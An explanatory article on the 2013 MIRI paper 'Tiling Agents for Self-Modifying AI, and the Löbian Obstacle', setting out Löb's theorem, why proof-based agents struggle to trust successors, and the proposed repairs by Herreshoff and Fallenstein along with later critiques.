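# Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle: the 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff

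## How one agent approves another, and why Löb's theorem gets in the way

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* is a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how an advanced AI could keep the goals its makers intended. The paper examines how an agent that acts only on mathematical proof could approve building a successor that reasons as it does and shares its goal. This includes self-modification, since an agent that rewrites its own code is building its replacement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call a design "tiling" if an agent with that design can approve another like it, which can approve another in turn, without end, like one tile repeated across a floor. The obvious way to build such an agent fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. They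 call this failure the Löbian obstacle.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did the original work. According to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), they refined it substantially with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and further at another workshop in April 2013. The version of 7 October 2013 is still labelled "Early Draft".

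Yudkowsky hoped the paper would clear up a confusion about stable self-modification. It doesn't offer a design for a real AI, and he called its content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work." He defended it by comparison with chess. A recipe for perfect play with infinite computing power is far from a working chess program, but someone who can't give even that recipe is confused about what playing chess involves. He granted that the analogy might not hold. The paper also doesn't predict that Gödel's incompleteness theorems will limit machine intelligence, though it is easy to mistake for that old argument.

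In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein, a Bristol University researcher who had attended two of MIRI's workshops, called the proof-only agent a toy model, since no realistic AI will prove that its actions turn out well. But she defended the use of proof because an AI that goes through billions of rewrites accumulates the risk of every one of them. An AI would keep its goal with 99% probability over a billion rewrites if the risk at each were one in 100 billion. Sampling can't establish a figure that low, especially for a successor that will act in situations nobody can simulate beforehand. A valid proof from true axioms adds no new chance of error at each step, and Fallenstein knew of no other method that gives comparable confidence.

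### The model

The paper starts with a deterministic world that the agents know completely, and introduces sensors and probability only later. A parent agent, A1, is deciding whether to build a successor, A0. Both want only that the outcome satisfy a condition G. Both reason in a theory T, which is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. T is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

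In the paper's example, the task is to fill two registers with numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12, so the right numbers are 2 and 6. A correct pair pays $20, untouched registers pay $0, and a wrong pair costs $1,000. G is therefore the $20 outcome. The $0 outcome is the paper's "null outcome", written ∅, which is the harmless default if the successor never acts.

A0 writes a pair of numbers only if it has found a proof in T that writing them achieves G. A1 builds A0 only if it can prove that the result will be G or ∅. It needs the "or ∅" because it may be unable to predict whether A0 will find a proof. If A1 had to prove that building A0 yields the $20, it would more or less have to solve the puzzle itself. Instead, it only has to rule out the $1,000 loss. An agent in the middle of a longer chain can use this looser test for everything it does, because if its successor's result is G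 or ∅, so is its own.

### The licensing proof

To license an action is to approve it because a proof shows that it leads to an acceptable outcome. A1's attempt to license the building of A0 runs as follows, with x and y standing for whatever numbers A0 might choose:

1. If A0 writes x and y, then T contains a proof that writing x and y achieves G. (A1 reads this off A0's code, which leaves the registers alone until a proof has passed the check.)
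2. If T contains a proof that writing x and y achieves G, then writing x and y does achieve G. **(This step needs the soundness schema.)**
3. So if A0 writes any pair at all, the outcome is G.
4. If A0 writes nothing, the outcome is ∅.
5. A0 either writes something or doesn't, so building A0 leads to G or ∅.

Apart from step 2, the argument is code inspection and elementary logic. The soundness schema contains, for each sentence, the statement "if this sentence is provable in the theory, then it is true". A human engineer who had chosen T for the job would accept every one of these statements about T, because she would not have chosen T if she thought it proved falsehoods. But A1 has to carry out the argument inside T.

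A1 gets stuck even in the simple register example. Suppose it wants to rule out that A0 writes 3 and 3. A1 can easily prove that 3 + 3 is not 8, but A0 acts when it finds a *proof*, so A1 has to show that T contains no proof that 3 + 3 = 8. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that T lacks this proof would show that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency. Since A1 reasons from the same axioms as A0, it can't rule out that A0 writes 3 and 3.

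### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is the general form of this difficulty. Let □S mean "T contains a proof of S". By the theorem, if T proves □S → S, then T already proves S. T can therefore prove "if S is provable, S is true" only for sentences it already proves, where the guarantee isn't needed. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a primer on the theorem by Patrick LaVictoire, MIRI's papers kept citing the theorem because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

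The proof relies on three facts about provability in a theory T like PA. First, if T proves A, then T proves □A. Second, T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. Third, T proves □A → □□A. Gödel's diagonal construction also gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → S. L means "if this sentence is provable, then S". Now suppose that T proves □S → S.

1. T proves L → (□L → S), because that is half of the equivalence.
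2. So T proves □L → □(□L → S), by the first two facts.
3. So T proves □L → (□□L → □S), by carrying provability across the inner implication.
4. T also proves □L → □□L, and this simplifies the previous line to □L → □S.
5. Add the supposition □S → S, and T proves □L → S.
6. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. Since T proves L, it proves □L, and with line 5 it proves S.

Nothing in this depends on what S is about.

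Suppose we give A1 the whole soundness schema for its own theory as axioms. One of these axioms is "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1." By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, reach the same conclusion using Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The axiom amounts to saying that the theory is consistent, and a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

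The problem remains even if A1 trusts T only about sentences of the form "this action achieves G", which are the only ones the licensing proof uses. Löb's theorem applies to one sentence at a time, so adding the schema for just these sentences still gives the theorem's premise for each pair of numbers. It follows that T proves, for every pair, that writing it achieves G. T now proves that writing 2 and 6 will earn $20, and that writing 3 and 3 will too. Since every action is provably acceptable, an agent that acts on the first proof it finds may well lose the $1,000.

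Fallenstein and Soares find the same collapse in a richer model, where an agent has a fallback policy and departs from it only if it has a proof that the alternative has at least as much expected utility. If the agent trusts its own theory about just these comparisons, the theory proves that every alternative is at least as good as the fallback, so any policy used as the fallback would be the worst one.

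### Handing over to weaker successors

A theory can't contain its own soundness schema and stay consistent, but it can contain the schema for a weaker theory. Adding PA's soundness schema to PA gives PA+1, adding PA+1's schema to PA+1 gives PA+2, and so on. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can complete the licensing proof for a successor that reasons in PA, because step 2 is one of its axioms.

If the parent reasons in PA+3, it can approve a successor that reasons in PA+2, which can approve one in PA+1, which can approve one in plain PA. This third descendant can still fill the registers with 2 and 6, but it can't approve a successor that reasons even as strongly as it does. Fallenstein and Soares describe the same limit for agents that start from set theory. An agent that starts seven layers above it can justify seven rewrites this way and then no more. They put the word "solution" in quotation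 marks and find it not particularly satisfactory.

Each handover also reduces mathematical ability. A standard example is Goodstein's theorem that a certain kind of sequence of whole numbers, which typically grows enormous, always eventually falls to zero. PA+1 can prove this for all starting numbers at once, while PA can only prove it for each starting number separately. An agent that hands over from PA+1 to PA therefore leaves behind a successor that can't prove the full theorem, which is an odd result for a process supposed to model self-improvement.

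One might try to start higher. The ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity: after 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω, then ω+1, and so on. The theory PA+ω contains every finite layer at once, and an agent that reasons in it can license a successor in PA+n for any finite n it likes. But it can't license one in PA+ω, since that would be its own theory. It has to choose a particular n. If it chooses a million, then a million further descendants are possible and the line ends as before. Starting at ω+1 adds one step before the choice. Starting at twice ω gives the line two such choices, with a finite countdown after each. No starting point escapes, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite. That is part of what it means for them to be well-ordered. (The paper's first repair does obtain an endless descent, by using theories that no such ladder of ordinals ranks.)

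### Three principles that conflict only together

The obstacle depends on three demands, each of which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff think reasonable for a self-modifying agent. Dropping any one of them removes the obstacle.

The *Vingean principle*, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, says that a parent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. A parent that can work out every move of its successor gains little intelligence by building it. The licensing proof therefore uses the variables x and y to cover whatever A0 might write. Without the principle, A1 could solve the puzzle itself, build a device that writes 2 and 6, and prove by ordinary arithmetic that the device earns $20, without needing the soundness schema.

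Under the *tiling principle*, an agent should be able to approve successors of its own design. Without this requirement, having each successor use a weaker theory than its predecessor would be a good solution until the sequence of theories ran out.

The *naturalistic principle* says that an agent should reason about itself and its successors as parts of the world, and judge the building of a successor by its effects, like any other action. This rules out a special permission such as "you may always build an exact copy of yourself", which would remove A1's need for a licensing proof. Such a permission would allow a copy even where a copy does harm, and it would give no guidance about a successor with one improved subroutine. Fallenstein and Soares build the principle into their model, which treats a choice to self-modify like a choice to move a robot's arm. They contrast this with AIXI, Marcus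 Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general agent, which assumes that its future versions will go on maximizing expected utility and so never has to prove that they will.

### What would count as a solution

The paper sets four tests for a way around the obstacle.

*Indefinitely tiling trust* requires that an agent can approve a successor, which can approve another, for any number of generations, without their theories falling below some fixed strength. The chain of agents that starts from PA+3 fails at the fourth descendant.

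*Reflectively coherent quantified belief* requires an agent to accept that a claim holds for all numbers if it has established that it can prove the claim for each number. Plain PA fails this requirement. For example, PA proves that every instance of Goodstein's theorem has a proof in PA, but it does not prove the theorem itself.

*Reflective trust* requires that an agent be able to trust its own reasoning, not just that of another system it hands over to. In principle, every agent in an endless chain could rely on the next agent's theory without being able to give any reason to trust its own. Löb's theorem rules out full reflective trust for ordinary theories, so a solution has to find a weaker form that is still useful.

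*Naturalistic trust* means that the parent should be able to go from "my successor has concluded that this action achieves G" to "this action achieves G", as a claim about the world. A rule that approves successors because their code matches the parent's might produce the right decisions, but it would fail this test.

### "Just demand a proof"

Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student who worked on software verification, argued that the whole problem was an artifact of a naive strategy in the comments under *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser on the forum LessWrong. He suggested requiring every proposed modification to come with a proof that it is safe. The AI would have to do without safe modifications that have no such proof, but he didn't think that was much of a restriction. The AI also chooses its modifications, so it can favor ones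 that are easy to verify. For instance, it might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and reason about the movements between them, which a computer can do mechanically. Methods like these can establish a lot about real programs, even though the general problem is undecidable.

Fallenstein replied that the work on the obstacle starts from this demand. The rule "modify only with a proof of safety" is A1's rule. The difficulty, which has nothing to do with undecidability, appears when the proposed successor follows the same rule and the AI has to prove that *this* successor is safe. She also pointed out that Steinhardt's confidence in his own proposal rested on the step from "there is a proof that the modification is safe" to "the modification is safe". He was entitled to that step as an outside observer, but an AI that reasons in the same theory as its successor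 is not entitled to it.

The logic seems right, and Steinhardt agreed that the naive argument fails. But he denied that anyone needs it if the AI can analyze the successor directly. In the paper's terms, he was prepared to give up part of the Vingean principle and build only successors whose behavior the parent can bound in some detail. Fallenstein answered that the first AI will build a second, and the millionth will be built by a predecessor far more capable than anything alive now, on principles that neither the programmers nor the first AI understand. Nobody today can check the millionth AI's behavior case by case. The only argument available is the general one that safe agents approve only safe agents, and it runs into the problem in step 2.

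Steinhardt and Fallenstein didn't settle their disagreement. Steinhardt wanted a concrete system that hits the obstacle, and said the examples he knew from verification suggested it wouldn't arise. Fallenstein could offer only formal toy models, because nobody knew how to write down a realistic AI. In the same thread, Christiano made a more modest case for the research, arguing that people manage to reason that "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", but that no formal framework yet captured how they do it.

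## The first repair: an endless descending sequence of theories

The chain of agents that starts from PA+3 ends because each successor uses a weaker theory, and after three steps that theory is PA. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first repair is an endless descending sequence of theories. The parent reasons in a theory T₀, its successor in T₁, the next agent in T₂, and so on (so the numbers now rise from parent to successor). Each theory *trusts* the next, meaning that it contains the next theory's soundness schema. Every agent can then complete the licensing proof for its successor without trusting its own theory. The version that works is Herreshoff's, and *Vingean Reflection*, a post on open problems from a later MIRI workshop, calls it "Marcello's Waterfall".

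### The naive sequence

The obvious definition is that Tₙ consists of PA plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". No theory here trusts itself, so it looks as if Löb's theorem has nothing to get hold of. But the theories all have the same definition apart from the numbering. If we take a proof in T₀ and add 1 to every index in it, we get a proof in T₁. A proof of 0 = 1 in T₀ would therefore become a proof of 0 = 1 in T₁. T₀ can verify that this renumbering works, so it can reason as follows:

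1. If T₀ proves 0 = 1, then T₁ proves 0 = 1. (This is the renumbering.)
2. If T₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. (This is an axiom of T₀.)
3. But 0 is not 1, so T₀ does not prove 0 = 1.

T₀ proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The same argument applies to every other theory in the sequence.

The sequence is well defined, even though each theory is defined in terms of the next and there is no starting point. Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein proved this at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, and Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, wrote up the proof. Gödel's diagonal construction defines all the theories at once, which gives a sequence that fits the definition. Löb's theorem shows that there is only one such sequence. Suppose that two sequences fit, and that PA proves they coincide. Every theory in either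 sequence contains PA, so inside each theory the axioms about one sequence are interchangeable with the axioms about the other, and the sequences do coincide. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that they coincide, then they coincide". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that they coincide.

This gives another proof that the naive sequence fails. A sequence of theories that each prove everything satisfies the naive definition, because if Tₙ₊₁ proves every φ, the axioms of Tₙ yield every φ too. Only one sequence satisfies the definition, so every theory in the naive sequence proves everything.

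### Herreshoff's condition

Herreshoff's repair, the "infinitely descending soundness schema", makes the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. The axioms of Tₙ are now those of PA together with, for each sentence φ, the axiom "if ψ(n) and Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ".

For any particular n, a computer can check whether n encodes such a proof. Assuming ZF is consistent, it never does, so PA proves each of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. Each Tₙ therefore proves its own condition, ψ(n), and so proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound without any condition. But PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. This blocks the renumbering argument, which requires a proof that every theory in the sequence proves the next one sound.

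Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate this with a toy case in which ψ(n) means "n is less than 3", so the condition fails at 3. The extra axioms of T₃ all begin with a false condition, so they add nothing, and T₃ is PA. T₂ trusts T₃, which makes it PA+1. T₁ is then PA+2 and T₀ is PA+3. This is the old countdown, which is consistent. In the real sequence, the cut-off is at ZF's first contradiction, if there is one.

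The consistency proof relies on that "if". We can list the theories one per line and call the first line where ψ(n) is false the first bad line.

1. Reason in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then some number encodes a contradiction, so there is a first bad line, n.
2. As in the toy case, Tₙ is PA, the theory before it is PA+1, and so on up to T₀, which is PA+n.
3. ZF proves that PA+n is consistent, whatever n is. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent". Turned around, this is "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent".
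4. Now stop reasoning in ZF, and suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. Its contradiction has a finite proof, which ZF can check. By step 3, ZF would then prove its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, ZF would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too.

If T₀ is consistent, so is every later theory. If T₁ were inconsistent, its proof of a contradiction could be verified in T₀, so T₀ would prove that T₁ is inconsistent. But T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent, so T₀ would itself be inconsistent. The same argument applies to each later theory in turn.

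The agents in this sequence keep the mathematics that the chain from PA+3 lost along the way. Each Tₙ trusts a theory that contains PA, so each Tₙ contains PA+1. This means each Tₙ trusts a theory that contains PA+1, so it also contains PA+2, and so on through every finite layer. Every agent in the sequence can therefore prove Goodstein's theorem.

### A false belief about ZF

The drawback is that T₀ proves a false statement, that ψ(n) fails for some n. If we add to T₀ the assumption that ψ(n) holds for every n, all the conditions are met and a contradiction follows much as it did for the naive sequence, so T₀ refutes that assumption.

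An agent that reasons in T₀ believes that ZF is inconsistent. It also believes that its sequence of successors will end, because the agent at the first bad line will reason in plain PA and can't approve a successor like itself. Both beliefs are wrong if ZF is consistent. Yet the agent never runs into a contradiction, because for each particular n it can prove that the bad line isn't at n. Logicians call a theory like this ω-inconsistent because it proves that some number has a property and also proves, for each particular number, that this number lacks the property.

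It's hard to say how much harm one such belief would do. An agent that holds it would expect a long enough search to find a contradiction in ZF, and would presumably act on that expectation if its goal depended on such a search.

### Quantified belief

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also say that the sequence meets the requirement of reflectively coherent quantified belief (the step from "I can prove every instance" to "every instance is true"). The mathematician Nik Weaver showed in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that no theory can meet it if the theory is consistent, contains PA and has a list of axioms that a computer can generate. Let S be such a theory, and let A(g) be the statement that g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S.

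1. Take any number g. If it doesn't encode such a proof, a finite computation confirms this, so S proves A(g).
2. If it does encode such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g).
3. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so S proves "for every g, S proves A(g)".
4. If S met the requirement, it would go on to prove "for every g, A(g)". But that is the statement that S is consistent, which S can't prove.

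T₀ is a theory of this kind, so the claim fails as worded. A version involving two theories does hold: if T₀ proves that T₁ can prove every instance of a statement, then T₀ proves the statement for all numbers at once. This version is enough for Goodstein's theorem, but it concerns the successor's proofs, while the requirement was about the agent's own.

MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) introduces Weaver's paper as a response to the tiling paper. It links to comments by Fallenstein on another part of Weaver's argument, but to no reply from Yudkowsky or Herreshoff.

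### Why no such sequence can be sound

Replacing ψ with a cleverer condition can't avoid the false belief as long as each theory fully trusts the next and a computer can generate the sequence. Yudkowsky's note *The Procrastination Paradox*, one of seven from the December workshop, discusses this problem. According to Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013), the participants wrote these notes up quickly, during the workshop and in the days just after it, because earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts.

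The theorem has a short proof using Löb's theorem. Let K be the statement that every theory in the sequence trusts the next, and let C be the statement "if K is true, then every theory in the sequence proves that K is false".

1. Suppose that PA proves C, and that K is true.
2. Every Tₙ contains PA, so it proves C too. If we add K to Tₙ as an assumption, Tₙ can conclude that Tₙ₊₁ proves K false.
3. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so under the assumption K it concludes that K is false. An assumption that refutes itself is false, so Tₙ proves outright that K is false.
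4. This shows that if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can carry out the argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves C.
5. PA proves only truths, so C is true. If K is true as well, every theory in the sequence proves that K is false, and so every theory in the sequence proves a falsehood.

So any agent in such a line must believe that the trust breaks down somewhere, even though it never does. Herreshoff's agents happen to believe that it breaks down because ZF is inconsistent.

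The procrastination paradox shows what this can do to an agent's behavior. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants a certain button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave the choice to the next step. It presses unless it can prove that the button will still get pressed if it waits. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. In both cases the button gets pressed, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

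An agent using Herreshoff's theories expects the button to be pressed because it falsely believes that its line of successors includes one that has only PA. That successor couldn't justify any further delay and would therefore press the button.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent that reasons in ordinary set theory does better here. It can't trust its next version, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. In this case the Löbian obstacle protects the agent, so a fix that removes the obstacle must also avoid the paradox.

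Logicians had already found much of this in work on reflection principles. Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, studied sequences in which each theory asserts the soundness of the next. He said that they "rest on presumption" and called their theories "thoroughly ungrounded". Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, give a version of Visser's proof that is nearly the same as Herreshoff's. Their theory n asserts the soundness of the next one unless some number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF, and they prove consistency by the same argument about where the first contradiction would occur. They use a weaker base theory than PA. Their six references do not include the 2013 paper, so the two lines of work seem to have had little contact.

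Logicians also found a limit to what each theory in such a sequence can prove about the next. A theory is 1-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "some number passes this computable test". Herreshoff's theories are not 1-consistent, since they prove that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. A theory is 2-consistent if it also proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, the pair (x, y) passes this computable test". Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved that no infinite computable sequence of 2-consistent theories has each theory proving the 2-consistency of the next. Such sequences do exist for 1-consistency.

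Their proof resembles the renumbering trick. It uses the fact that removing the first theory from a descending sequence leaves another descending sequence to show that a weak theory of arithmetic, together with the assumption that such a sequence exists, would prove its own consistency. The result is stronger than the MIRI theorem, which assumed trust about every sentence. The falsehood in the proof above, "K is false", already has the form "there is an x such that every y", so trust about sentences of that form is enough for that proof.

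Łełyk and Walsh also consider sequences that a computer can't generate. How complicated the definition of a 2-consistent sequence must be depends on how one encodes a sequence of theories in arithmetic. Under one encoding, 2-consistent sequences appear just past the computable ones, where a computer could list everything that is *not* an axiom but could not list the axioms. Under another, they need still more complicated definitions. Neither result helps an agent, which has to compute the axioms its successor will use. In his survey *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), Walsh sums up the choice as one between sequences that are complex to describe and sequences that contain unsound theories. His interest is almost the opposite of MIRI's, because the difficulty of building these sequences helps him explain why the theories mathematicians use never seem to form one.

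### Trusting only that the successor is consistent

Full trust makes the theories unsound, so one can require only trust in consistency. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a construction that she and Paul Christiano worked out at the workshop. Her Tₙ adds to PA the single axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". (Her ψ uses ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice.) As before, Tₙ proves ψ(n) and therefore that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The first-bad-line argument shows that all the theories are in fact consistent. These new axioms assert only consistency, so they are true and the theories are sound.

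Consistency is a much weaker guarantee than soundness, but it is enough for some goals. One example is "the world is never destroyed", assuming a computer could check whether the world still exists at any given time. If Tₙ₊₁ proved that an action is safe in this sense and the action was not safe, the world would be gone at some particular time. Tₙ₊₁ could also prove this by calculation, so it would be inconsistent. Because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, an agent using Tₙ can conclude that the action is safe. The same reasoning works for any goal of the form "every number passes this test", where the test is computable.

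It doesn't work for "the button gets pressed at some time", because no single observation can refute that statement. An agent that uses these theories has no reason to believe a successor's proof that the button will get pressed later, so it presses the button now. *Vingean Reflection*, which calls this design the "Consistency Waterfall", also finds that the design avoids the procrastination paradox.

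Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximize utility, as long as the agents discount later rewards and the relevant quantities are computable. They rewrite "plan A is at least as good as plan B" as the statement that, for every pair of cut-off times, A's reward up to the first time plus the most it could receive afterwards is at least B's reward up to the second. A computer can check each case, so consistency is again enough.

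Each handover loses some mathematical strength, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't prove this itself. But if strength is measured in the standard way, by a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, the loss must eventually stop. The ordinals never rise along the sequence, and they can't fall forever, which is the same fact that ruled out every ladder starting from PA+ω. So from some point on they stay the same. Fallenstein conjectured that all her theories have the same ordinal as PA, though she hadn't had time to check. Her theories are weaker than Herreshoff's in at least one way, because they can't prove Goodstein's theorem. Adding true statements of the form "every number passes this test" to PA never yields that theorem.

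The construction does not need set theory either. Fallenstein notes that the condition can refer to contradictions in T₀ itself instead of in ZFC. The whole sequence is then consistent if PA is consistent, PA plus "PA is consistent" is consistent, and so on for every finite number of steps.

Logicians had this result earlier, too. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with the theorem that there is a computable sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves the next consistent, and one of the books they cite for it dates from 1985. The theorem also says, as Fallenstein found for her sequence, that PA can't prove for all n at once that Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ consistent. If it could, the theories would be inconsistent.

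### One theory or many

In the discussion of the workshop results, a commenter objected that sequences like these are pointless because any computable sequence of theories collapses into a single theory, which an agent might as well use from the start. Fallenstein agreed that in a sequence where each theory trusts the next, T₀ already contains all the others, because whenever Tₙ₊₁ proves something, Tₙ can verify the proof and derive the same result. But she denied that this makes the later theories useless. T₀ plus "T₀ is consistent" is stronger than T₀, so if the existence of a stronger theory were a reason not to use a weaker one, nobody could use any sound theory, including PA. And the later theories are useful because an agent that reasons in T₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁ but not one that reasons in T₀.

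Her reply seems right, but it also shows a problem that the design leaves unsolved. An agent in the sequence can approve a successor that uses the next theory, but not an exact copy of itself. It could act on a conclusion its successor reached, but not on the same conclusion from a copy. *Vingean Reflection* describes an odd consequence for an agent with a strict safety requirement. The agent can't prove that it will remain safe if it stays as it is, but it can prove this of a version that uses the next theory, so it has a reason to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code.

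## The second repair: safety for an unspecified number of steps

The paper's second repair, by Benja Fallenstein, gives every agent the same sound theory, whereas the theories in Herreshoff's sequence all differ and each proves something false. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the second repair "parametric polymorphism", after a programming technique in which one piece of code handles any type of data. MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists it among the three problems that showed the most progress at the April 2013 workshop.

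### One theory with an unknown number in it

Fallenstein starts with PA and adds a constant, κ. It stands for some whole number, but no axiom gives its value. Call the new theory Tκ. Besides the axioms of PA, it has one new axiom for each sentence φ:

> If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with κ replaced by κ − 1.

Suppose φ is "the bridge stands for κ years". If Tκ proves φ and κ is greater than 0, the axiom implies only that the bridge stands for κ − 1 years. The same reduction by one applies to any statement about κ that Tκ proves.

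Tκ is sound if its theorems are true whichever whole number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on κ:

1. Let κ be 0. The new axioms all begin with "if κ > 0", so they make no claim. The axioms of PA are true, so everything Tκ proves is true when κ is 0.
2. Suppose that everything Tκ proves is true when κ is 4. Now let κ be 5 and take any new axiom. If Tκ doesn't prove φ, the axiom makes no claim. If Tκ does prove φ, then φ is true when κ is 4.
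3. But "φ with κ replaced by κ − 1", read with κ as 5, means the same as φ read with κ as 4. So the axiom is true.
4. The same reasoning leads from any number to the next, so Tκ is sound for all of them.

The proof depends on the fact that "Tκ proves φ" is a claim about strings of symbols. Its truth doesn't change with the value of κ, even if φ contains the symbol κ. Fallenstein's first attempt at a proof was faulty because her notation blurred this.

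Löb's theorem applies only if a theory proves "if S is provable, then S". If S contains κ, the new axiom leads from the provability of S to a different sentence, in which κ − 1 replaces κ. If S doesn't contain κ, as with 0 = 1, the replacement changes nothing, but the condition κ > 0 remains. Tκ can't prove that condition, because its theorems are all true when κ is 0. Adding the axiom κ = 12 would give a theory that proves Tκ is consistent, but that theory is stronger than Tκ, just as PA+1, which proves PA is consistent, is stronger than PA.

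### A horizon that moves with the agents

An agent that acts at time *t* has to prove in Tκ that its action is safe until *t* + κ. Suppose κ is 5, a parent acts at time 10, and its successor will act at time 11. The parent needs safety until 15. The successor's rule requires a proof of safety until 11 + 5, or 16, but the parent can trust that proof only with κ lowered to 4. This still gives the parent the safety it needs, because 11 + 4 is 15.

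The parent doesn't know that κ is 5, so its licensing proof covers every case:

1. If the successor takes an action at time 11, Tκ proves that the action is safe until 11 + κ. (The parent reads this off the successor's code.)
2. If κ > 0, the action is safe until 11 + (κ − 1), which is 10 + κ. (This uses the new axiom.)
3. If κ = 0, the parent needs safety only until time 10, which it can check without relying on the successor's reasoning.
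4. So building the successor is safe until 10 + κ. (As before, a successor that does nothing is harmless.)

Tκ is sound for every value of κ, so if an agent proves that an action is safe until *t* + κ, the action is safe until *t* + 1, *t* + 2 and every later time. The agents' designers can therefore conclude that it is safe forever.

Unlike an agent in Herreshoff's sequence, an agent here can approve an exact copy of itself, provided that the copy acts one step later. It also has no reason to expect its line of successors to end. According to a reply in the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a later forum post, an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ, so it can always tile. The reply was to a reader who had assumed that some agent far down the line would find that κ had run out. The design also avoids the procrastination paradox, in which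 every agent leaves a button for the next one to press. Tκ can't prove that an endless line of waiting agents will press the button, because that is false.

### What the agent can't conclude

We know that κ could be any number, but the agent can't use that fact. With 0 = 1 as φ, the new axiom amounts to "if κ > 0, Tκ is consistent". If the agent could replace κ with 1 in its theorems, it could prove its own theory consistent, and by Gödel's theorem that theory would be inconsistent. So an agent may be able to prove that building a successor is safe until *t* + κ but not that it is safe until tomorrow.

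The agent also can't prove any ordinary mathematics that PA can't. If a theorem of Tκ doesn't mention κ, replacing κ with 0 throughout its proof makes the new axioms trivial and leaves a proof in PA. For example, PA proves that every instance of Goodstein's theorem is provable, so Tκ proves "if κ > 0, Goodstein's theorem is true". But Tκ can't prove the theorem without that condition, so the design doesn't meet the requirement of reflectively coherent quantified belief.

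If we fix κ, the parent again relies on a weaker theory than its own, even though both agents have identical axioms. This is because it trusts its successor's theorems with κ reduced by one. With κ set to 3, Tκ proves the same ordinary arithmetic as PA+3, and with κ set to 2, the same as PA+2. MIRI lists a December 2013 note by Fallenstein whose title reports "decreasing mathematical strength" in one formalization of the construction.

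Naturalistic trust is missing too. If the successor proves that a bridge will hold, the parent can conclude only that the bridge will hold if κ > 0. The timed rule still lets the parent rely on its successor, because the successor acts one step later, which makes up for the step lost when the parent trusts the successor's proof. But an agent acting at time 10 can't rely on a twin that acts at the same time. If κ is 5, the twin proves its action safe until time 15, but the first agent can trust that proof only until time 14, one step short of what it needs.

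### Acting on what is "assertible"

Nik Weaver's response starts with two agents of this kind. A machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and looks for proofs on its behalf. When the assistant reports that it has proved some sentence A, the machine can't act on the report alone. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

Weaver shows that it isn't enough to let the machine treat "A is provable" as permission for whatever A permits, because the machine might prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. He credits this example to Cameron Freer. Ignoring all mention of provability would be worse. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Removing the references to proof turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

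Weaver instead adds a predicate, "assertible", to the machine's theory. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a proof in some fixed system. His axioms allow the inference from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse. Allowing the reverse inference would mean accepting every justification as valid, including those that use that inference. He also drops the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility.

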